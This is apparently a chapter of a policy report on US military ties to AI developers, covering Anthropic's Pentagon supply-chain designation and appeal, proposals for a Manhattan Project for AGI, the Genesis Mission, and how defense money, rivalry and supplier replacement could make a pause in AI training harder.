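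Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Her objection is serious under either law, because both refer to sabotage and malicious functions, and it would be strange to put a supplier's published terms of use in the same category. The majority's best answer is that a secret refusal and a published one can do equal harm if a system fails when soldiers need it. However, soldiers would know about a published refusal in advance and could use a different system.

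The facts about Claude's refusals also seem less damaging than the majority suggested. The best-documented case involved the commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic did not use technical means to enforce its two limits on the military. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if such training is enough to create a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude any of them.

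### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling.

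Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

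Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Lin's March order protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its business with defense contractors that is unrelated to their Pentagon work. That protection could also change, because the government has appealed the order. The appeals court in California had put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

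### How rivals made the penalty work

Hegseth could punish Anthropic because other developers were willing to take its place. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude. Anthropic's limits had no lasting effect on how the military could use AI, except where its new suppliers negotiated limits of their own.

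Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They did so in their personal capacities, while their employers were supplying the Pentagon. Many others also supported Anthropic in that court, including former military leaders and technology trade associations. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

Anthropic had little Pentagon revenue to lose, but it could have lost far more if the ban had spread to other customers. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the ban. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

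The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown anyway. Lin replied that this growth came after the March injunction, so it couldn't show what the full ban would have done. The growth does suggest that customers will stay with a company that is fighting the Pentagon if they like its product and a court is protecting them. But some companies may leave even when the law doesn't require it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only in its marketing department may decide that keeping it isn't worth the trouble of proving to the Pentagon that no other department uses it.

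Other developers could conclude from this that they should never refuse the Pentagon anything. They could also conclude that limits are safer when they refer to existing law, as OpenAI's do, or when the company doesn't argue about them in public. Any of these conclusions would make developers that want limits on lawful uses less likely to ask for them, or make the public less likely to hear about them.

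### Would a developer that slowed its research face the same penalty?

Anthropic refused permission for certain uses of a model that the Pentagon already had. A developer that slowed its research or paused training would leave all existing permissions in place, so Hegseth's main complaint, that a company wanted a veto over operations, wouldn't apply.

A supply-chain risk designation would also be harder to justify, because leaving a model unchanged doesn't sabotage or manipulate anything. The Pentagon could argue that a company willing to stop research for moral reasons might also withhold security fixes, and judges might accept this, given the D.C. Circuit majority's deference to the defense secretary. But the majority upheld Anthropic's designation partly because it thought the Pentagon had not acted over the company's support for regulation. The government couldn't rely on that reasoning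 if it designated a developer for advocating a slowdown.

But the Pentagon wouldn't need a designation to drop a developer that had slowed down. The January strategy favors developers that deliver new models quickly, so a company with nothing new would gradually lose orders to its rivals, and no court would see this as punishment. The company would lose far more business from commercial customers, who would be leaving for the same reason. For a developer slowing down alone, ordinary competition is probably a bigger deterrent than anything the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

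A developer that slowed down could also lose the advantage that protected Anthropic. The NSA reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and in April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, less than two months after Trump promised never to do business with the company again. Anthropic could refuse two uses and still get a meeting because it had something the government wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. A company that fell behind the frontier would have much less to bargain with if the government turned against it.

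If a slowdown bound every major developer, the government's threat to replace a company would be much weaker, because no rival would have a newer model to offer. The government would have to persuade the companies or compel them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials have considered compulsion, but he was talking about taking an existing product without its restrictions. Forcing a company to invent a better one would be much harder, because its researchers could quit.

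## AI leadership as a security need, and proposals for a Manhattan Project

Some people want the government to go beyond demanding existing models from developers and run a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), paid for with public money and modeled on the Manhattan Project's race to build the atomic bomb. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at nearly every intellectual task. The proposal grows out of the belief that American security depends on leading the world in AI, which presidents of both parties have written into policy since 2024. People who hold this belief see a slowdown as dangerous in itself. The government hasn't started a crash program to build AGI. President Trump has compared the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is quite different from building AGI.

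### From leadership to dominance

President Biden made AI leadership a security goal on October 24, 2024, when he signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25. His first objective was that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He warned that losing the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security and weaken human rights and democratic norms abroad.

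The same day, his economic adviser argued in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security in the coming years. A pause in training would put that lead at risk unless rivals paused too.

Biden's push for AI leadership included safeguards. He told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers would check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could act maliciously on its own. Other agencies were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. Because the institute's tests were voluntary, they gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing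 a model.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order. NSM-25 stayed in force for another 16 months.

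In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compared AI to the space race and argued that the US had to win because the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House's announcement (2025). The plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommended research on how to understand and control models, as well as government tests of their security risks. Biden had justified such work partly by the need to protect the public, but the plan's main reason for the research on control was that the military can't safely use unpredictable AI where lives are at stake.

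Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the idea of an AI race into orders in the strategy the Department of War issued in January 2026. He wanted an "AI-first" force that redesigns its processes around AI instead of adding AI to old ones. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", a phrase Biden had used for AI with protections for safety and rights. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth used it for AI that understands that the department's mission is warfighting and doesn't advance a social or political ideology.

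Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, with the memorandum that also told agencies to get new models to their staff without delay. The memorandum set the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary and told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

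Experts disagree about how much this changed. In his part of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" because both presidents held human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticized Trump for telling agencies to respect civil liberties but giving them little guidance on how. These views could all be right, since Horowitz was mostly comparing accountability rules and the others were mostly comparing priorities.

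For a pause, the most important similarity between the two presidents' policies is that both treated American leadership in AI as a security need, and a new president might do the same. The most important difference is that Biden's third objective was to build a stable international framework for governing AI, which is roughly what an international pause would need, while Trump's memorandum has no such objective. It also directs intelligence agencies to watch for foreign AI governance policies that threaten American security or competitiveness.

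### What happens when AI becomes a matter of survival

International relations scholars call this kind of change "securitization". *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of the theory. In ordinary politics, people bargain, weighing security against money, freedom and other goods and settling for compromises. A leader can try to take an issue out of this bargaining by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation. Such an attempt is a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the audience, such as Congress or the public, accepts that the threat justifies measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or breaking the usual rules.

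Rubio's "non-negotiable" is a clear example of such a move, and Hegseth's order to treat risk as if the country were at war comes close to asking for emergency measures. But the move has only partly succeeded. Hegseth's board can't waive laws, courts have reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and developers still negotiate terms. Congress hasn't granted the kind of powers or money it approved in the Second World War.

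The security framing doesn't always favor speed, because officials who think a model is powerful enough to matter for national security may well want to hold it back. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese academic analysis that describes American policy as a "securitization trend", reports that the Commerce Department put Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls a week after Trump's June memorandum. The department feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get them. Anthropic then switched off access to both models worldwide while it worked out with the department how to restore it. The controls limited who could use the models but did nothing to stop Anthropic from training better ones.

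The theory also applies to people who want a pause. Many of them say that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, which is also a claim about survival, and they ask for unusual measures in response. This puts officials in an awkward position, because they have to weigh one side's fear that the country may not survive a pause against the other's fear that nobody may survive without one. The theory can explain why the two sides find it hard to compromise, but we can't use it to determine which threat is real.

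### Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AGI project in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research themselves, which will speed up progress and lead to AI far beyond human ability ("superintelligence") soon after AGI. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. He argues that China is still in the race and could catch up by stealing American research, because the developers' security is poor. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a summary of the essays, includes his prediction that the developers would leak key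 breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He concludes that no startup can handle superintelligence, and that only a government can protect it and put it under a proper chain of command.

In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the leading developers to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a government-led project. He doesn't think this requires outright nationalization, and suggests the developers' relationship with the government might look more like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. He expects the core researchers to move to a secure site.

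Cost may no longer be the main obstacle to a government AI project. Aschenbrenner calculated that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of national output at their peak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts that share at about $100 billion a year today, roughly the planned yearly investment in Stargate, a private data-center project led by OpenAI and its partners. AI developers are already spending on this scale, so a government project would mainly add secrecy, protection against spies and central control.

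Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI safer. A country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can slow down for some months while its researchers work out how to control the next system, and still be ahead. For someone who worries about losing control of AI, this is probably the best argument for racing.

The weakness is that someone has to decide to use up the lead. The leader would have to know how far ahead it was, which is hard when rivals work in secret, and officials who had spent years trying to win would have to accept a smaller advantage. The lead is also small, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Aschenbrenner would say that this is why developers need better security, but locking up the weights doesn't stop a rival from narrowing the gap through its own research or by training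 on the answers of an American model that anyone can pay to use.

Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to gain if governments and investors take his forecasts seriously. That is a reason to check his argument carefully.

### The commission's recommendation

On November 19, 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, officially made a similar proposal in its annual report. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

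The commission suggested two main tools. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The Pentagon would also give AI projects a "DX rating", according to MeriTalk, which is the highest priority in the system the government uses to put defense orders ahead of others. A company with a DX-rated order must generally fill it before competing orders. If the Pentagon used this rating for AI chips, a chipmaker might have to supply the national project before its other customers.

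Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on industry. So the commission's plan resembles the Pentagon's existing agreements with AI developers more than a government takeover of them, though it would involve far more money and make AGI the explicit goal.

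The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a stricter standard. A system that equals an ordinary accountant meets the first standard in accounting but not the second. Unlike the effort to build a working atomic bomb, a race to AGI under this definition has no obvious finish line or point at which to stop and ask whether to continue.

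### Was China racing?

The case for a crash program depends heavily on what China is doing. Jacob Helberg, who was a member of the commission and a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

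The report does describe a close contest in technology generally. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes it as saying that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. But a country can compete hard in batteries, drones and chatbots without trying to build AGI. Lovely also looked at China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. He read its target of an industry worth one trillion yuan as a goal for ordinary industrial growth. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

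Lovely's criticism that the report lacks evidence is more serious than the others, because the commission's job is to study China and it was asking for something like a wartime effort. The report's reference to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" is embarrassing but has little bearing on China's intentions. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, and they might be hiding a secret program.

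When Axios asked Kuiken about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models surprised many Americans in January 2025, he said the United States should always assume that China might be further ahead than it seems, and shouldn't wait for spies to confirm it. This is a sensible reason to watch China closely and protect American research, but a less convincing reason to race. If a lack of evidence that China is ahead never counts, nothing China did could show that it was safe to slow down.

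DeepSeek's success also showed that Chinese companies could build strong models, but not that their government was running a crash program. This distinction would matter in negotiations. If China's leaders mainly want economic growth, they may be willing to limit the most dangerous research, but if they have already staked their security on AGI, they probably won't be.

The original Manhattan Project is a warning that a race can easily outlast the threat that started it. The scientists began it out of fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb program, but the project went on, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Common Dreams uses this history to argue against an AI version, noting that the government suppressed the scientists' dissent under wartime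 secrecy. A defender could answer that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so the United States would soon have needed its own anyway.

### What the government built: the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration repeatedly compared its AI efforts to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department wrote in a post, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). When Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

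The Genesis Mission is a program to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's largest supercomputers and decades of research data. Under the order, the department links them with secure cloud services in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers can use it to train models on scientific data, and to have AI agents test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Trump gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It has 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

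The frontier developers take part as suppliers and partners. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The agreements left the companies independent, with their own research programs and products.

The order set no budget and left funding to Congress. In December 2025 the department announced investments of just over $320 million in the mission. Aschenbrenner estimated that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost about $100 billion a year, roughly 300 times as much. The department already pays for its laboratories and supercomputers from other parts of its budget, so the mission has more resources than the announced sum, but still far fewer than a crash program would. The developers' spending is much closer to Aschenbrenner's figure.

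The Genesis Mission also has a different goal from a crash program for AGI, which would try to build the most capable general model as fast as possible, probably in one secure place. Genesis uses AI, including models companies have already built, to work on particular scientific problems. Much of it would therefore continue during a pause in training more capable general models, although a broadly written pause might also cover some of the scientific models it trains.

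Genesis does have a military side. The Energy Department designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and in his January strategy Hegseth promised that the Pentagon would support and use the platform. In his June memorandum, Trump told the Energy Department to develop ways to apply AI to national security missions through Genesis. The program could therefore grow into something closer to what the commission wanted, but that would take a new goal and much more money.

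In the article with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, accurately describes the government as a large customer for a technology that it didn't design, can't replicate and can't easily do without. The government was in charge of the Manhattan Project and could decide when to stop, whereas companies still make most of those decisions about AI.

### Would winning the race make the country safer?

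Advocates of racing mainly argue that if the United States doesn't race, another country could build superintelligence first. That might let it disable an enemy's weapons, dominate the world economy or make new discoveries faster than anyone could respond. Even if this is unlikely, the consequences would be too large for a government to ignore. Most Americans would prefer that a democracy build superintelligence first. When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

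This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone while China continues, but a weaker one against an agreement that stops both. It also doesn't answer the question Kuiken was asked, because if nobody can control the system, it hardly matters which country built it.

Another objection to a Manhattan Project for AI is that China would try to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defense supplier Scale AI, argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want the United States to compete, including by building more chips and drones. But if the American government openly set out to build superintelligence, China would have good reason to fear permanent defeat. Its sabotage could start with spying and cyberattacks on data centers, and in the worst case it could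 bomb them. The government couldn't hide the project, because it would need huge amounts of power and thousands of workers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat of sabotage already exists in both directions, and that it could keep the peace much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did in the Cold War. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Neither country would rush to build superintelligence, because each would expect the other to sabotage the attempt.

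Someone who favors a race could reply that the United States can protect its data centers, spread them out or improve its defenses against hackers, and that a cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. China might not notice the decisive moment until too late, or might not dare to start a war over an AI system. But these replies make the race sound more dangerous, since they depend on China failing to see what is happening or deciding to accept it. They are better reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace than reasons to start a crash program.

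In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. On that assumption, a rival about to lose the race might go to war to prevent it. Developers in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of what they built. If they did keep control, a few people in one government would hold a power that courts, legislators and voters might not be able to check, which would endanger even the winner's democracy.

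Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on their view that the race to superintelligence is what game theorists call a "trust dilemma". Each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and it races only because it fears the other will. People often treat an arms race as a "prisoner's dilemma" instead, in which racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the outcome is worth 10 to the United States if both countries hold back, 7 if only the United States races (it wins, but might lose control of its AI), 2 if both race, and 0 if only China races. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the United States can choose it without being certain that China will do the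 same. Being able to check what China is doing would make the United States more confident that China will hold back.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 12 instead of 7, because the winner would almost certainly keep control of its AI. Racing is then better at every value of *p*, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely a hurried winner is to lose control. The case for racing is much stronger if that is very unlikely than if the chance is one in three.

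The racers can also question *p*. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to confirm that no company or army anywhere was training a forbidden model, and a cheater might gain a great deal before anyone noticed. Whether inspectors could detect cheating in time is probably the most important practical question about an international pause, and it can't be answered with the theory.

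Other critics object to the comparison with the bomb itself. The National Interest (2025) supports US competition in AI, but argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of decades of publicly funded basic science and open exchange with allies, especially Britain. On this view, a secretive three-year sprint would copy the least important part of that history. Supporters of a race could fairly answer that AI has already had decades of open science, and that the next step is engineering on a huge scale, which the Manhattan Project did well.

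Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs "space and time" to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Gibbons does find some of the comparisons useful, including one about individual power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which many members of Congress and the public dislike. The heads of a few AI companies can also release a model on their own authority, and people who misuse it could harm millions. A nuclear launch kills directly, while the harm from a model depends on what its users do later.

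Aschenbrenner would agree with much of that, since he also thinks these decisions are too important to leave to startups. But Gibbons wants the government to have time to prepare, while Aschenbrenner wants it to take charge so that it can win. Both see a larger role for the state, which could use that role to speed up AI development or slow it down.

The nuclear powers had an arms race, but they also negotiated test bans, inspections and limits on weapons. Officials who cite the Manhattan Project are choosing the part of that history in which the government decided to go as fast as it could. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear history, some of which concern international agreements and domestic safety rules as well as military strategy. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even when AI and nuclear technology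 differ a lot.

### Calls for nationalization from the left

In 2026 several people on the left also called for the government to take over AI companies, but mostly for reasons other than national security. In June Senator Bernie Sanders wrote *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* for the New York Times. He wanted ordinary people to share in the wealth AI creates and have a say in how it develops, though he also mentioned the fear that AI could escape human control. Under his plan, the companies would hand over stock to a public fund.

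Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that public ownership should go beyond half. The socialist magazine also published the opposite view in *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that employers want AI to cheapen labor and that changing the owner wouldn't change this. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover only if investors abandon the two companies, and argues that public models could serve democratic values instead of profit.

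Some executives take nationalization seriously. Palantir CEO Alex Karp warned that people who want to nationalize the developers had momentum, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Fortune itself objected that most of these companies lose enormous amounts of money, so a public stake could turn out to be a bailout.

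These proposals could make a pause easier or harder. A government that owned half of OpenAI could use its shareholder votes to support slowing down. But its stock might lose much of its value if OpenAI stopped building better models, and voters expecting a share of the profits might object.

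## How defense ties could make a pause harder

Defense ties could make a later decision to slow AI development harder or less likely. They could do so in at least six ways. Developers could come to depend on Pentagon money, and the military on a steady supply of new models. Officials could fear falling behind a rival. The Pentagon could replace any developer that holds back. Secrecy could hide dangers from outsiders, and more officials and contractors could stand to lose from a pause. The contracts, budgets and orders are fairly well documented, but their effect on a decision about a pause is mostly inferred.

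### Money

Pentagon money could make a developer resist a pause if the developer couldn't easily do without the money and expected to lose it by pausing. For most developers, public figures don't show that even the first condition holds.

A two-year, $200 million agreement is worth at most $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its amended securities filing, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The figure for SpaceX's AI business, which includes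 xAI but also leases out computing power, comes from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $25 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 0.25% |
| Google (all of Alphabet) | $127.6 billion | 0.02% |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI business) | $7.6 billion | 0.33% |

Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day that quarter, so a full year of payments at the ceiling would equal about 13 hours of revenue. The actual payments were probably far smaller, since the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company at the start. No single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

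SpaceX is the exception, since one-fifth of its $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue came from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion, or 37 times the yearly ceiling on xAI's agreement. Much of this work is launching satellites and astronauts, which a pause in AI training wouldn't affect. But the people who decide whether xAI pauses also have to protect the rest of SpaceX's business. SpaceX told investors that good relations with government agencies are crucial to it, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

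Defense revenue could also grow. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $55 billion for a Pentagon group that works on autonomous systems, up from $225 million the year before, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Most of that would presumably buy drones and other hardware. If 5 percent of the $55 billion (a hypothetical share) went to OpenAI, the company would get $2.75 billion a year, about 7 percent of its revenue at the current rate. OpenAI would notice losing that much, but it would still be a small part of the business.

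The government can do much more damage through a developer's other customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or drop purchases. When export controls led Anthropic to take two new models offline in June, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to consider a government willing to "switch off its flagship product overnight". But the Commerce Department doesn't need a defense contract to impose export controls, so the government would have this leverage even if the Pentagon bought nothing.

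Commercial money is a much bigger obstacle to a pause than defense money. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. To pay for that, it has to sell models that customers prefer to its rivals', and a company might struggle to do that if it stopped improving its models while its rivals continued.

### Reliance on new models

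The military could also resist a pause if it plans around models that don't exist yet. Commanders would first adopt current models, then design projects that assume better ones will arrive every few months. A pause would disrupt those projects, and the people responsible for them would object.

There's good evidence that the Pentagon is planning this way. Besides the 30-day target for new models, Hegseth's January strategy tells the CDAO to measure how quickly its priority projects deploy AI. The CDAO must report the results monthly to the research and engineering chief, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy also requires systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace "at commercial velocity". This makes the military less dependent on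 any one developer, but the benefit of replacing parts quickly depends on somebody producing better ones.

This mechanism is limited because existing models keep running during a pause. The military would lose improvements it had expected, which would be less disruptive than losing a service it relies on.

Projects that can't work without a better model are the main exception. If the Pentagon bought thousands of drones on the assumption that more reliable software would arrive by 2028, a pause could leave many of them in storage. The $55 billion request makes this more plausible, though it is unclear how much of that equipment would need a better frontier model. Many drones use small, specialized models, which a pause might not cover.

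Cyber defense is another exception, because an old model can become less useful when attackers get newer ones. That loss depends on what other people's models can do, as does most of the military disadvantage of a pause.

### Fear of falling behind a rival

An example with invented numbers shows how a military cost could change a government's decision. Suppose a government pauses AI development whenever the expected harm it avoids is greater than the cost of pausing. Let *p* be the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *C* the cost of the pause. The government pauses if

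*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm and a pause would cause 20 units of losses, such as delayed medicines and lost profits. A pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 20 / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If the armed forces expect to lose a further 30 units from a pause, total losses are 50 and the threshold rises to 5 percentage points. A government that thinks a pause would lower the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points would pause in the first case but not in the second.

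The extra 30 represents lost advantage over rivals, not lost service. If China keeps training better models, its planners and hackers may improve while America's do not. If China stops too, most of this loss disappears.

The expected military loss from pausing depends on how likely China is to continue. If inspections reduced that chance to one in five, the expected loss would be 6 instead of 30. The threshold for pausing would fall to 26 / 1,000, or 2.6 percent, and the government in the example would pause after all.

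Rivalry also reduces the benefit of pausing, because a disaster could come from a Chinese model. If the United States paused alone, it would remove only the danger from its own models. Suppose an agreement that stopped both countries would lower the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points, but an American pause alone would lower it by only 3. The US government would then gain half as much from pausing alone as from the agreement, and it would give up more.

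Hegseth clearly sees falling behind as a serious risk. In remarks quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), published after the president rejected the September call for a slowdown, argues that this thinking lets the administration oppose slowing down on the grounds that it is strategically dangerous.

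Nobody has shown that a pause would hurt the military anywhere near as much as Hegseth assumes. The harm depends on how much military advantage a newer model gives, and the public evidence on that is poor. The Iran campaign can't settle the question, because Maven, the aircraft and years of planning all contributed to the result. A six-month lead in hacking could be very valuable for a while, but the same lead in summarizing reports would probably matter much less, since plenty of older models do that well.

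### Replacing developers that hold back

If the Pentagon can easily switch to a rival, a developer that slows down loses business, and the military still gets newer models from someone else. Executives who would prefer to slow down may therefore decide that doing so alone is pointless.

The Pentagon has made switching AI suppliers a policy. Hegseth said in January that it wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Air University. Defense One (2026) reports that his "any lawful use" order gave officials 180 days to comply. The order makes it harder for a company to look for a more flexible office within the department. According to an analysis from Fudan University, buying from many companies at once weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules. Fudan is a Chinese university and unlikely to be neutral about the American military, but the Pentagon's treatment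 of Anthropic supports the point.

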